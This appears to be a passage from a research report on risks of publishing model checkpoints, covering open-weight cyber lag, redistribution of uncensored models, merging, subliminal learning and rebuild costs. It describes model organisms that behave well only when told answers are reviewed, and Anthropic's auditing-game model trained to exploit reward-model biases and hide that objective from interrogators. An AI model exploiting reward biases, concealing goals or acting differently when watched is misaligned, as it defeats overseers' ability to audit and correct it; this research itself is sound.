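*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives a narrower estimate that covers only hacking. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The newer range reflects two kinds of test.

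The first test was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. They ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years' experience, and each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months.

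The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. In the main simulation, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they include no active defenders. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try hard to get the best out of them.

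The same model was thus four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports later measurements of the lag, which was six to seven months on an October 2026 index of cyber skills and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

An average hides this spread. If the lag is one month for one skill and seven months for another, the average is four months, and a group that relied on that average when withholding a model for either skill would be wrong by three months. Open-weight developers may also have no reason to work on the skill that worries the group, or they may all be competing to improve it.

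Progress is uneven over time as well. In April 2026, AISI tested two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. It warns that GLM-5.2's results do not predict when an open-weight model will make the same jump. When the best models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

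All of these figures describe the best models, which few research groups train. A university's from-scratch model may be less capable than open-weight models that anyone can already download. In that case, withholding it doesn't delay anyone's access to its capabilities, unless it has an unusual specialised ability.

For a frontier company, a delay of several months is short but usable, provided the right people can work with the model in the meantime. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. The fixes then have to reach users quickly. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Firefox's developers had published those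 fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

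## How published checkpoints spread and are modified

A group that publishes a checkpoint usually uploads it to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The group can later edit the model's page, make people request access, or delete the upload, but it can't control copies that other people have put in their own accounts or on other sites. Those copies can appear quickly, as a well-documented case from 2022 shows.

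### GPT-4chan after its removal

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, published GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI with 6 billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Many users of that board express racist and other hateful views, and the model learned to write like them. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, Kilcher used bots running the model to post over 30,000 messages on the board within a few days. When he then published the weights, he included the code for running the model on a server but not the code for the bots.

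Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first said that the model could stay because its page carried clear warnings, according to the AI Incident Database, though the company switched off the box that let visitors try it. The company soon restricted who could download the model, then blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. In *Conditions for availability*, a public discussion on the model's page, a staff member later announced that the block was indefinite. He wrote that the company appreciated the research interest but could find no licence or access rule that would ensure only researchers used the model.

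Copies were already circulating. The Internet Archive's record of one, titled *GPT-4chan Model*, lists Kilcher (2022) as the creator and dates from 7 June, four days after the release. Commenters on the blocked page told each other where to find copies, and the manual for text-generation-webui, a program for running models at home, also included directions to them. A year after the block, in a thread titled *1 years aniversay since model blocked*, users were still helping each other run the model, and their main complaint was that it needed too much memory. The model also seems to have returned to Hugging Face, where an unrelated account uploaded files with matching names. They total 24.2 GB, about the right size for 6 billion weights at four bytes each.

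The block removed the easiest way to get GPT-4chan and probably deterred some casual visitors, but anyone willing to spend an evening searching could still get the model.

Kilcher defended the release by saying that people could do the same harm with GPT-J or GPT-2. The Gradient replied that GPT-4chan came already tuned for hate speech, which saved a would-be spammer some work. Both points seem right, which suggests that the release mainly made the harm easier to do. Kilcher had used a public base model and a dataset that other researchers had already published, so both would have remained available even if every copy of GPT-4chan had been deleted. v2ray later trained a namesake, *GPT4chan-8B*, on 4chan data.

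Deleting a model can also prompt people to copy it. In the GPT-4chan discussion, a commenter writing for a Californian company announced that it would make extra backups of models that others might consider inappropriate. Users copied models on a larger scale in 2025, after Civitai, a site for image-generation models, announced that it would remove models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how hundreds of users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, some using software that moved them in batches. Civitai had given uploaders a short grace period, which also gave them time to copy the models. A group that wants to withdraw a checkpoint is more likely to succeed if it acts early and without notice, before many people have a reason to save a copy.

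Hosts can do more than a single group can, but they too have limits. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) call models one of the hardest moderation problems platforms have faced, because a model can both contain objectionable content and serve as an open-ended tool. They examined incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and found the hosts' main practices, such as licences and restricted access, important but limited.

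### Smaller copies for ordinary computers

Many people who copy a checkpoint also compress it, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8.1 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. The compressed model is usually a little less accurate but behaves much like the original.

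The best measurements of this copying come from research on helpful-only models, better known as "uncensored" models. Most of these are made by hobbyists, but they are shared on the same websites as research checkpoints.

The most detailed study is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the research company 10a Labs published in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in several languages and the accounts of known makers. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 discarded about 30% as irrelevant and classed 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies of them. The rest were 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets. No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown.

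The people who make uncensored models and the people who compress them are mostly different. The researchers found at least 1,055 makers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed. Most makers published a single model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The largest takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work.

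10a Labs concludes that deleting an original model does little to reduce its availability, because each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies. But a single maker's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, or about nine each, while the other 3,279 originals average fewer than two. Some may have none. Deletion can still work for an obscure checkpoint if nobody has compressed it or kept a private copy.

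A group that wants to recall a popular model would have to ask the redistributors to delete their copies too. This is easier because only a few redistributors are large, but they would have to agree, or the host would have to remove the copies. After the researchers had collected their data, one of the three largest accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed models. The researchers say those models survive as copies elsewhere, though they don't count how many.

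Other hosts spread uncensored models further. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched five other sites for the models in their cybercrime study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one. Smaller hosts often mirror Hugging Face's models to fill out their catalogues, so a model can reach them without anyone selecting it individually.

Access rules tend to be lost when a model is re-uploaded. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the re-uploader needn't require a login, even if the original developer did. A group that approves each download by hand therefore controls access only through its own page, as Meta learned with LLaMA.

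### Why the counts of uncensored models differ

Four counts of uncensored models appeared in 2025 and 2026, and they range from about 3,500 to almost 12,000.

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for keywords associated with missing safeguards and found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) in 1,303 accounts. His keywords included "roleplay", so he probably counted some models whose makers had no particular interest in removing refusals. He tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average (74.1% in an earlier version of the article), compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Like the researchers at 10a Labs, he found that a few accounts dominate distribution. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads he could track.

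Lin and colleagues used family relationships between models to find uncensored ones. They started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and a similar number they knew to have safeguards. From the models' descriptions, they mapped which models each one derived from and what data it had learned from. They then used a machine-learning system to label the rest from this map, on the principle that a model trained from an uncensored parent on toxic data is probably uncensored too. The system identified 11,598 uncensored models among the 17,104 they had collected. The researchers examined 84 of the models it identified and judged all of them uncensored.

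NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under the name of one technique for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. WXXI News carried the story, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, in May 2026.

| Source | Count | Data up to | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |
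| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, including "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals, plus 8,164 compressed copies | March 2026 | Models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards |
| WXXI News (NPR) | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models that Hugging Face lists under one technique |

Most of the disagreement comes from two choices, one of which is whether to count compressed copies. About 75% of the models in Lin and colleagues' count are compressed versions of others, and without them the total falls from 11,598 to 2,951. NPR's figure covers a single technique but exceeds 10a Labs' total for originals of every kind, so the site's listing probably includes copies too.

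The other choice is whether "uncensored" covers any model that doesn't refuse requests or only models that someone modified to behave that way. Lin and colleagues include base models that never learned to refuse. Their most downloaded example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from a reputable company, with almost 20 million downloads. 10a Labs counts only models whose makers removed safeguards on purpose.

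According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until a free program automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. At those rates, roughly 1,900 of the 3,471 originals the company counted appeared after Lin and colleagues had finished collecting data.

A group deciding whether to publish can best estimate how many distinct alternatives exist from the number of originals, and how far its own checkpoint might spread from the number of copies. Neither number is a good measure of use. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across all the models he tracked, but one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million by itself. Hugging Face counts a new download when the same person fetches a model again on another machine.

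### New models made from the checkpoint

Compression leaves a model recognisably the same. Other people can also build something new from a checkpoint, which makes the connection to the original group harder to see.

Suppose a group starts with a base model whose weights are W and makes a change F. Someone who downloads the result and fine-tunes it further adds a change of their own, U. The new model's weights are

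W + F + U

The group's change is still in there unless the later training happened to undo it. Model merging combines the weights of two or more models without any training. In the simplest case it takes the average, so a merge of the group's model with another derivative of the same base gives

½(W + F) + ½(W + U) = W + ½F + ½U

Half of the change in the weights remains, although its effect on behaviour may not be halved. People also merge models using more complex formulas, and they often merge repeatedly. Lin and colleagues describe one role-play model that combines six others in three stages.

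The original group can't stop any of this once people have the weights. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses and put a warning on the model's page, but both tend to get lost. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that, from parent to child models, licences tend to become more permissive, and the pages describing the models become shorter and rely more on templates and automatic text. They did not count lost safety warnings, but shorter, automatically written pages are likely to omit them.

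According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two steps removed from their origin. Someone who downloads such a model may have to read several pages to learn where it came from, and sometimes the information is missing. 10a Labs couldn't identify the base model for 6.3% of the repositories it studied.

People can also train another model on the checkpoint's outputs, without copying any of its weights. Lin and colleagues found 398 public datasets containing harmful material. Language models had written 55 of them, including 11 that were written by uncensored models, according to the datasets' descriptions. Once such a dataset is public, deleting the checkpoint does not affect the dataset or the models people train on it.

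### Checkpoints inside applications

Developers can also build a checkpoint into an application, whose users may never learn which model it uses. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. GPT-5 classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous, including general chatbots and programs for processing documents.

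Ease of installation seems to matter more here than the number of models available. Of these projects, 43% mention Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a compressed model with a single command, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new uncensored models. A research checkpoint is therefore unlikely to end up in many applications unless someone compresses it and lists it in a catalogue like Ollama's.

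After a group publishes a checkpoint, its remaining control over applications is mostly legal. Lin and colleagues identified 98 uncensored models used by 52 commercial websites, although the licences of 25 of those models forbade commercial use. One service had renamed its models, which hid their origin from customers. A group can enforce its licence only against people it can find, and it has no usage traffic that would help find them.

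Other deployments can be detected over the internet, but the developer cannot remove them by deleting the original upload. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, and the internet-scanning firm Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models in 130 countries. Nearly half were configured to let the model use tools, for example to run code. Most of these machines run the same handful of popular models, so the finding is better evidence of how widely a major release spreads than of how widely a typical research checkpoint does.

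### Hidden flaws in derivative models

Someone who builds on a model organism may not know about its flaw, particularly if they received the model through a compressed copy or a merge with no description on its download page. This is less of a problem with uncensored models, because people who download one generally know what they are getting, and many choose it because it is uncensored.

Testing may not reveal the flaw either. Kane and colleagues' model organisms, for instance, behave well when their instructions mention that someone will review their answers. A developer who fine-tuned one of them would find nothing wrong if the test instructions happened to mention a review.

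There is good evidence that people copy models without looking at them closely. One of the three largest redistributors in 10a Labs' study had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the uncensored ones were incidental. An automated process like that could copy a research checkpoint as easily as any other model. It is much less clear that anyone would then use the copy in a product, since developers have thousands of better models to choose from and little reason to pick a small one with a strange fault.

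Whether the flaw would survive depends on how the checkpoint is modified. Compression is the most likely to preserve it, because it changes the weights only slightly. Lin and colleagues asked uncensored models 55 harmful questions each, before and after compression. The models answered 72% of the questions before compression and 68% after.

Merging gave less predictable results. Lin and colleagues describe a merge of one model that answered 85% of the questions with another that answered 47%. The merged model answered 58%, closer to the safer parent. But when GPT-4 rated the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5, the merged model scored 4.65, almost the same as the worse parent's 4.69 and well above the other's 3.83. Lin and colleagues also cite Hammoud and colleagues, who found that merging a safe model with an uncensored one often produces a model without safeguards.

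These tests concern missing refusals, which anyone can detect by asking a harmful question. A hidden objective or secret trigger may depend on a more delicate pattern in the weights, which averaging could either leave intact or weaken until it stops working. The results on refusals make it plausible that hidden flaws survive compression and merging, but they don't demonstrate it.

A student model trained on another model's outputs tends to learn flaws that are visible in those outputs, though a careful developer could notice and remove the bad examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

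Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when subliminal learning happens. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the teacher's instruction, and asked it 50 questions designed to reveal its favourite animal, 100 times each.

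Training on data that contained only numbers raised the share of answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as high as 50.4%. Filtering the data for mentions of wolves could not have prevented this.

But the effect was fragile. It appeared when the researchers trained an adapter of a suitable size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The best size differed between animals, and the preference for dolphins never transferred. The researchers found the effect in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers had the same system prompt in training and testing. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the figure dropped to 12.9%.

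Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. A developer who trains on a flawed model's outputs would therefore pick up its flaws by accident only if the conditions happened to be right. But behaviour passed on this way can be hard to detect in testing. In another run, the researchers trained the student model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one, so a developer who tested only under the usual prompt would have missed this behaviour.

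The results may not apply everywhere. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation holds. Nief and colleagues used an instruction to give the teacher harmless preferences, and a flaw trained into the teacher's weights might transfer more or less easily.

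People copy models automatically, model pages lose information, and some traits pass between models. The fear is that all three could happen to the same research checkpoint, but none of these studies documents a research group's deliberately flawed checkpoint ending up unnoticed in somebody's product.

A group that publishes a model organism can reduce the risk by putting the warning in the model's name as well as on its page. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 models on other sites by searching for the original names, so many copies evidently keep those names. The group can also publish what triggers the flaw, so that anyone who suspects a derivative can test for it.

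## Rebuilding a withheld checkpoint from a public base model

A group that never publishes its checkpoint avoids the copying and repackaging that follow a release. But someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose can still try to get it another way, or get a model similar enough to serve that purpose.

### What withholding adds to the cost

The calculation below is a deliberate simplification and comes from no published study. If a checkpoint is public, a misuser pays only D, the cost of a download, which is close to zero. If the group withholds the checkpoint, the misuser pays the lowest of three other costs, so withholding raises the price by

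min(R, S, T) − D

R, S and T are costs to the misuser, counting time and effort as well as money. R is the cost of rebuilding the model. S is the cost of using the nearest public substitute, an existing model that does roughly the same job. S includes the time needed to find the substitute and whatever the misuser loses because it is worse than the withheld model, and it is infinite if no public model can do the job at all. T is the cost of stealing the weights, either by breaking into the group's computers or by persuading someone to leak them, and it includes the risk of getting caught.

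The formula takes the minimum because someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one way to get it or a substitute. If rebuilding the model costs $200, even excellent security achieves little, and keeping the recipe secret doesn't help much if a good substitute is free. There is also little reason to steal a model that is cheap to rebuild, so theft matters mainly for expensive models such as the original LLaMA.

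The cost of rebuilding has four parts:

R = compute + data + skill + trial runs

Rebuilding a withheld checkpoint from a public base model takes compute, data, skill and trial runs. Compute is the price of chips for the training run that works. Data involves finding, writing or generating the training examples. Skill involves learning what to do or hiring someone who knows. Trial runs are the failed attempts, which take more chips and time.

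### The BadLlama figures

Gade and colleagues reported the compute costs for BadLlama. An imitator would need less than $200 for fine-tuning and, if Meta had kept the base model private, another $552,960 for pretraining.

Gade and colleagues don't estimate the cost of the other three parts. In an invented example, an imitator might spend 40 hours gathering data and learning the tools, value that time at $50 an hour, and waste five training runs at $200 each.

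| Cost | Public base | Private base |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the successful fine-tuning run | $200 | $200 |
| Compute for pretraining | $0 | $552,960 |
| Data and skill (invented) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Trial runs (invented) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $3,200 | $556,160 |

Most of the cost of rebuilding a withheld checkpoint is the imitator's own time if the base model is public, but almost all of it is pretraining if the base model is private. The table understates the cost in the private case, because the imitator would also need the pretraining data and might waste some very expensive runs.

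These totals cover only the cost of rebuilding BadLlama. In 2023 a misuser could instead download WizardLM-uncensored, which refused more often than BadLlama and gave less useful answers. Withholding BadLlama added practically nothing to the cost for misusers who could make do with this nearly free substitute. A misuser who needed BadLlama's better answers had to rebuild it, which cost under $200 in computing.

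The private-base column also applies only if the imitator needs that particular base. If a public base is good enough for the purpose, the imitator avoids the $552,960 cost. A private base is a strong barrier only while it can do something that public models can't.

### Whom withholding deters

A higher price stops only the people who would have paid the old price and can't or won't pay the new one. Let N(c) be the number of people who want to misuse the model and are willing and able to spend an amount c to get it. The number deterred is then

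N(D) − N(min(R, S, T))

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the model if it were a free download. Of these, 900 would spend up to $100 in money and effort to get it, 90 up to $1,000, nine up to $100,000, and one up to $1 million. If the cheapest way to get the model costs $3,200, withholding it stops 990 of them. Keeping the base model private too raises the cost to $556,160 and stops 999. Withholding stops none of them if they would all be satisfied with a free substitute.

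In this example, nearly all the deterrence comes from the first few thousand dollars of cost, because most potential misusers are only casually interested. The real mix of casual and determined misusers is unknown, but many more people would probably click on a link than spend a week training a model. Withholding should therefore work better against pranks and harassment than against organised crime.

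The number of people stopped can also be a poor measure of the harm prevented. If withholding a checkpoint stops 990 of the 1,000 people who would misuse it, but the other ten would do most of the damage, withholding prevents less than half of the damage.

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about falling costs in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They picture a curve of potential attackers, arranged by how much each would gain from an attack after costs. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers those costs without changing anyone's motives, so the whole curve shifts and more people find an attack worthwhile. In the invented crowd above, reducing the rebuilding cost from $3,200 to $500 would raise the number of remaining misusers from 10 to 100.

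Defenders get cheaper fine-tuning too, but Chan and colleagues argue that it doesn't help with defenders' main difficulties. States struggle to trace an attack because they lack sensors in the right places, and they struggle to punish attackers who live in another country. The researchers accept that cheap fine-tuning could help defenders find software flaws, and they don't settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall.

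Their main example is a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. They say that models of the time didn't seem helpful for this, so the argument is about later ones. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, to support the point that such attacks can fail through small errors of method. A group like that has the will and the money but may lack the skill, so withholding a model could stop it only by denying it that skill.

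### How fine-tuning became cheaper and easier to share

Chan and colleagues reviewed research that was lowering the cost of fine-tuning. Most of it affects one of the four parts of R.

Compute requirements fell for several reasons. A method that combined adapters with quantisation cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. Other methods kept most of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory, and moved each layer to the GPU only when it was needed.

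Synthetic data, written by a language model, could make specialised training sets cheaper. In 2023, some researchers found that training a small model on another model's answers improved it a great deal, while others found that it mostly improved its style.

The researchers also looked at ways to split the cost. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own machines over ordinary internet connections. One method took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as a data centre, over a network 100 times slower. People can also fine-tune separate models for separate skills and then combine them. Both approaches may raise the total cost, but each participant pays less. If 1,000 people split the pretraining bill for Llama 2 13B equally, each would pay about $553, before any loss of efficiency. Cost sharing matters more for models that are expensive to rebuild, since a $200 fine-tune hardly needs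 splitting.

Compute for simple fine-tunes keeps getting cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals from a newer model with 70 billion weights for less than $2.50. At that price, compute is practically no barrier, and the remaining barriers are data, skill and failed attempts.

Pretraining is also getting cheaper, but from a much higher starting cost. Chan and colleagues considered the objection that public bases will soon be irrelevant because everyone will be able to pretrain a model. In computer vision, the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every nine months. If the cost of training GPT-4 started at $100 million and fell at that rate, it would take about 12 years to reach $1,000. At the same rate, $552,960 would fall to $200 in between eight and nine years. Language models may improve faster or slower than vision models, but the estimate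 shows how large a head start a public base gives an imitator.

Chan and colleagues also list benefits of cheap fine-tuning, which lets small academic labs study models and lets people adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. A safety group that fine-tunes a public base model to make a model organism benefits from the same falling costs as the people it worries about.

### What publishing the recipe changes

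A group that withholds a checkpoint still chooses how much of the training recipe to publish. The table compares a paper that gives only the idea, the cost and the results with one that comes with everything needed to repeat the training.

| Cost to a misuser | Idea, cost and results only | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Roughly known in advance | Known exactly, but no lower |
| Data | The misuser has to find or write it | Free to download |
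| Skill | The misuser has to work out the details | The misuser follows instructions |
| Trial runs | Several, perhaps many | Few |
| Nearest substitute | May appear if someone succeeds | Likelier to appear, because more people can make one |
| Theft | No change | No change, but less reason to bother |

Anyone with the full recipe for a withheld checkpoint needs little more than compute to rebuild it, and for many fine-tunes compute is the smallest part of the work. For example, repeating one of Kane and colleagues' two-hour training runs would cost about $4 at $2 per GPU-hour.

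The recipe can also save work for people who never use it. Once one person has rebuilt the model and put it online, everyone else can download the copy, so S falls to almost nothing. *Badllama 3* makes this point about adapters, which are small files that one person can train and share for anyone with the base to add. A group that publishes a recipe therefore has to consider whether anyone will rebuild the model and share it, as well as how many misusers could do the work themselves. Someone clearly will for helpful-only models, since hobbyists already publish them by the thousand, but it may well be that nobody will for a small model with an odd flaw.

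Keeping the recipe private means a misuser must still assemble the data, work out the details and get through the failed runs. For a simple change this isn't much work, because the paper has already given away the most valuable information. A researcher with an untested idea may spend months on something impossible, but someone imitating a published success knows that the method works, roughly what resources it takes, and that a failed run means a fixable mistake.

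Chan and colleagues expected the code to be a fairly insignificant barrier, because there are many tutorials and free programs for fine-tuning. They also judged that removing safeguards needs no data that is hard to find. They were much less sure that this holds for fine-tuning that adds a dangerous ability. The data for that may be scarce, and some of the knowledge may exist only in experts' heads, so keeping the recipe secret protects more.

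Lermen and colleagues kept their exact method private. They could have protected it better only by hiding that it worked, but then they couldn't have warned anyone.

### Whether coding agents supply the missing skill

If lack of skill is a large part of the remaining barrier to rebuilding a checkpoint, coding agents could lower that barrier. These AI systems write programs, run them and fix the errors with little supervision, so a misuser who can't reproduce a paper might ask an agent to do it.

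In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and asked four AI agents to reproduce it. Each agent received the paper, whatever its researchers had released, and ample GPU time. A separate language model graded the attempts using the logs and files rather than the agent's own report, and its verdicts mostly matched those of human graders.

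| What the original researchers released | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The middle row applies to a group that withholds its checkpoint but publishes its recipe. This is also the most common practice at NeurIPS. Of 687 papers the researchers classified, 44% had code but no weights, 33% had everything, and 13% had no code.

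Missing code was a clearer obstacle than missing weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reproduced 14 of 34 papers with everything available, 9 of 33 without weights and 4 of 33 without code. The drop without weights could be due to chance, but the drop without code is too large for that. For the other three agents, having the weights made even less difference. Withholding the checkpoint while releasing the code therefore stopped few of the agents that could have succeeded with the weights.

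The average attempt cost $12.21, including the chips, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of the GPU time available to them, so money wasn't the limit. The most common mistake was to implement the method from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A competent person supervising the agent could catch that, though a beginner might not.

*RECLAIM* probably understates what a misuser could get from an agent. Salunkhe and colleagues counted a success only if the agent closely matched the published result, but a misuser needs only a model that works well enough. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 of the 33 papers without weights. It is also an open-weight model, so a misuser could run it with no company watching. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost.

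Newer models may do much better. In one test of scientific work reported in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. The test doesn't measure how well they rebuild models, but the spread suggests that the figures in *RECLAIM* will soon be out of date.

The agents in the study may have seen the released code during their own training, which would make the papers with code look easier than they are. Agents did worse on papers that needed more computing, and they succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts in the most demanding group. An elaborate training process may therefore be harder for agents to reproduce than a simple fine-tune.

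In a larger and rougher trial, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 1,221 people used coding agents in the summer of 2026 to check papers from ICML, another big AI conference. Hugging Face offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and applied. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid's summary of the results, reports that participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

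People can also write down the skill of replicating papers for an agent to use. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a reusable set of instructions and checks that an existing agent can load before it starts on a paper. The developers tried the set in twelve runs on four papers. A beginner who uses such a set can apply good practice without having learned it.

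These results look low partly because reproducing research is hard for people too. PaperBench, an earlier test, involved replicating 20 papers without their code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 27% and human experts scored 41%. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort in which the replicator reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. Withholding code can therefore stop a fair number of competent people from reproducing a complicated method.

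The evidence so far lacks a direct test of skill, in which beginners try to rebuild a model with and without an agent's help. It supports only the narrower claim that agents can already do a meaningful share of this work, unreliably, for about the price of lunch, and that they do it better when the group has published its code. A misuser can afford many attempts at that price, although they may all fail if the paper is too hard for the agent.

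### Anthropic's auditing-game model, rebuilt on Llama

The best-documented rebuild of a withheld model organism began with a March 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Anthropic researchers gave one of the company's Claude Haiku models a hidden objective, then had four teams of people investigate what was wrong with it, in an exercise they called an auditing game. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders had neither the finished model nor its base.

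In December 2025 a group that included Sam Marks, who had led the original study, published a copy built on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how they made it and how it compares with the original.

Developers often train a chat model using a second model, the reward model, which estimates how much people would like each answer. Reward models have biases, so a chat model can learn to earn high scores in ways that people don't want. The model organism's hidden objective is to exploit these biases wherever it can, and the researchers also trained it to conceal that it does so. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes that shouldn't have any and adds needless decimal places to numbers.

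The rebuild followed the original's three stages, and the researchers trained a separate adapter at each one.

First they trained Llama on machine-written documents from the original study. These documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, and training on them taught the model about those biases.

Next they taught the model to exploit the biases. They collected several answers to each of many ordinary questions, and another language model counted how many biases each answer exploited. They used a method called direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer answers with high counts to those with low counts. They left five biases out of this stage so they could later test whether the model had learned a general goal or just a list of habits.

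In the last stage, the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that hid its objective, using conversations Claude wrote to get the model to reveal it.

The second stage was simpler than in the original work, which used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) followed by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sheshadri and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it can require complex infrastructure that free software supports poorly. Chan and colleagues had expected such complexity to hold back people with few resources, but the replication suggests that a simpler method can sometimes replace reinforcement learning.

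But the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning alone, didn't work. The model exploited the five omitted biases less often after that stage than before it. An outsider who tried this would have had to notice the failure and pay for another run. Others can now avoid it because the researchers published the comparison.

#### How closely the copy matches

The copy shares the original's two main properties. After the second stage, it exploited biases more often, including the five it had never practised, and the final stage did not undo this. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned the general objective.

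The model also hides the objective. The researchers ran 100 automated interrogations after each stage of training. The interrogator got many confessions before the last stage but almost none after it, even when the researchers told the interrogator the secret or let it write the opening words of the model's replies.

The copy differs from the original in two measured ways. In the original study, auditors could sometimes expose the model's objective by having it write as someone other than the assistant. When it wrote the user's side of the conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, and when it continued a third-person description of "the assistant", 11.4% did. Both methods almost completely failed on the copy. With 100 samples of each, the first difference could easily be chance, since a 1.2% rate would produce no revealing samples about 30% of the time. The second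 difference is far too large for that, so the copy does seem harder to expose with third-person descriptions.

The other difference suggests that the copy learned the objective less deeply. The researchers showed each model news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, and then asked about something else. They tested whether the model acted on the preference more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than to, say, a mathematician. For the Haiku model, this gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. For the Llama copy, the increase was small and could have been noise.

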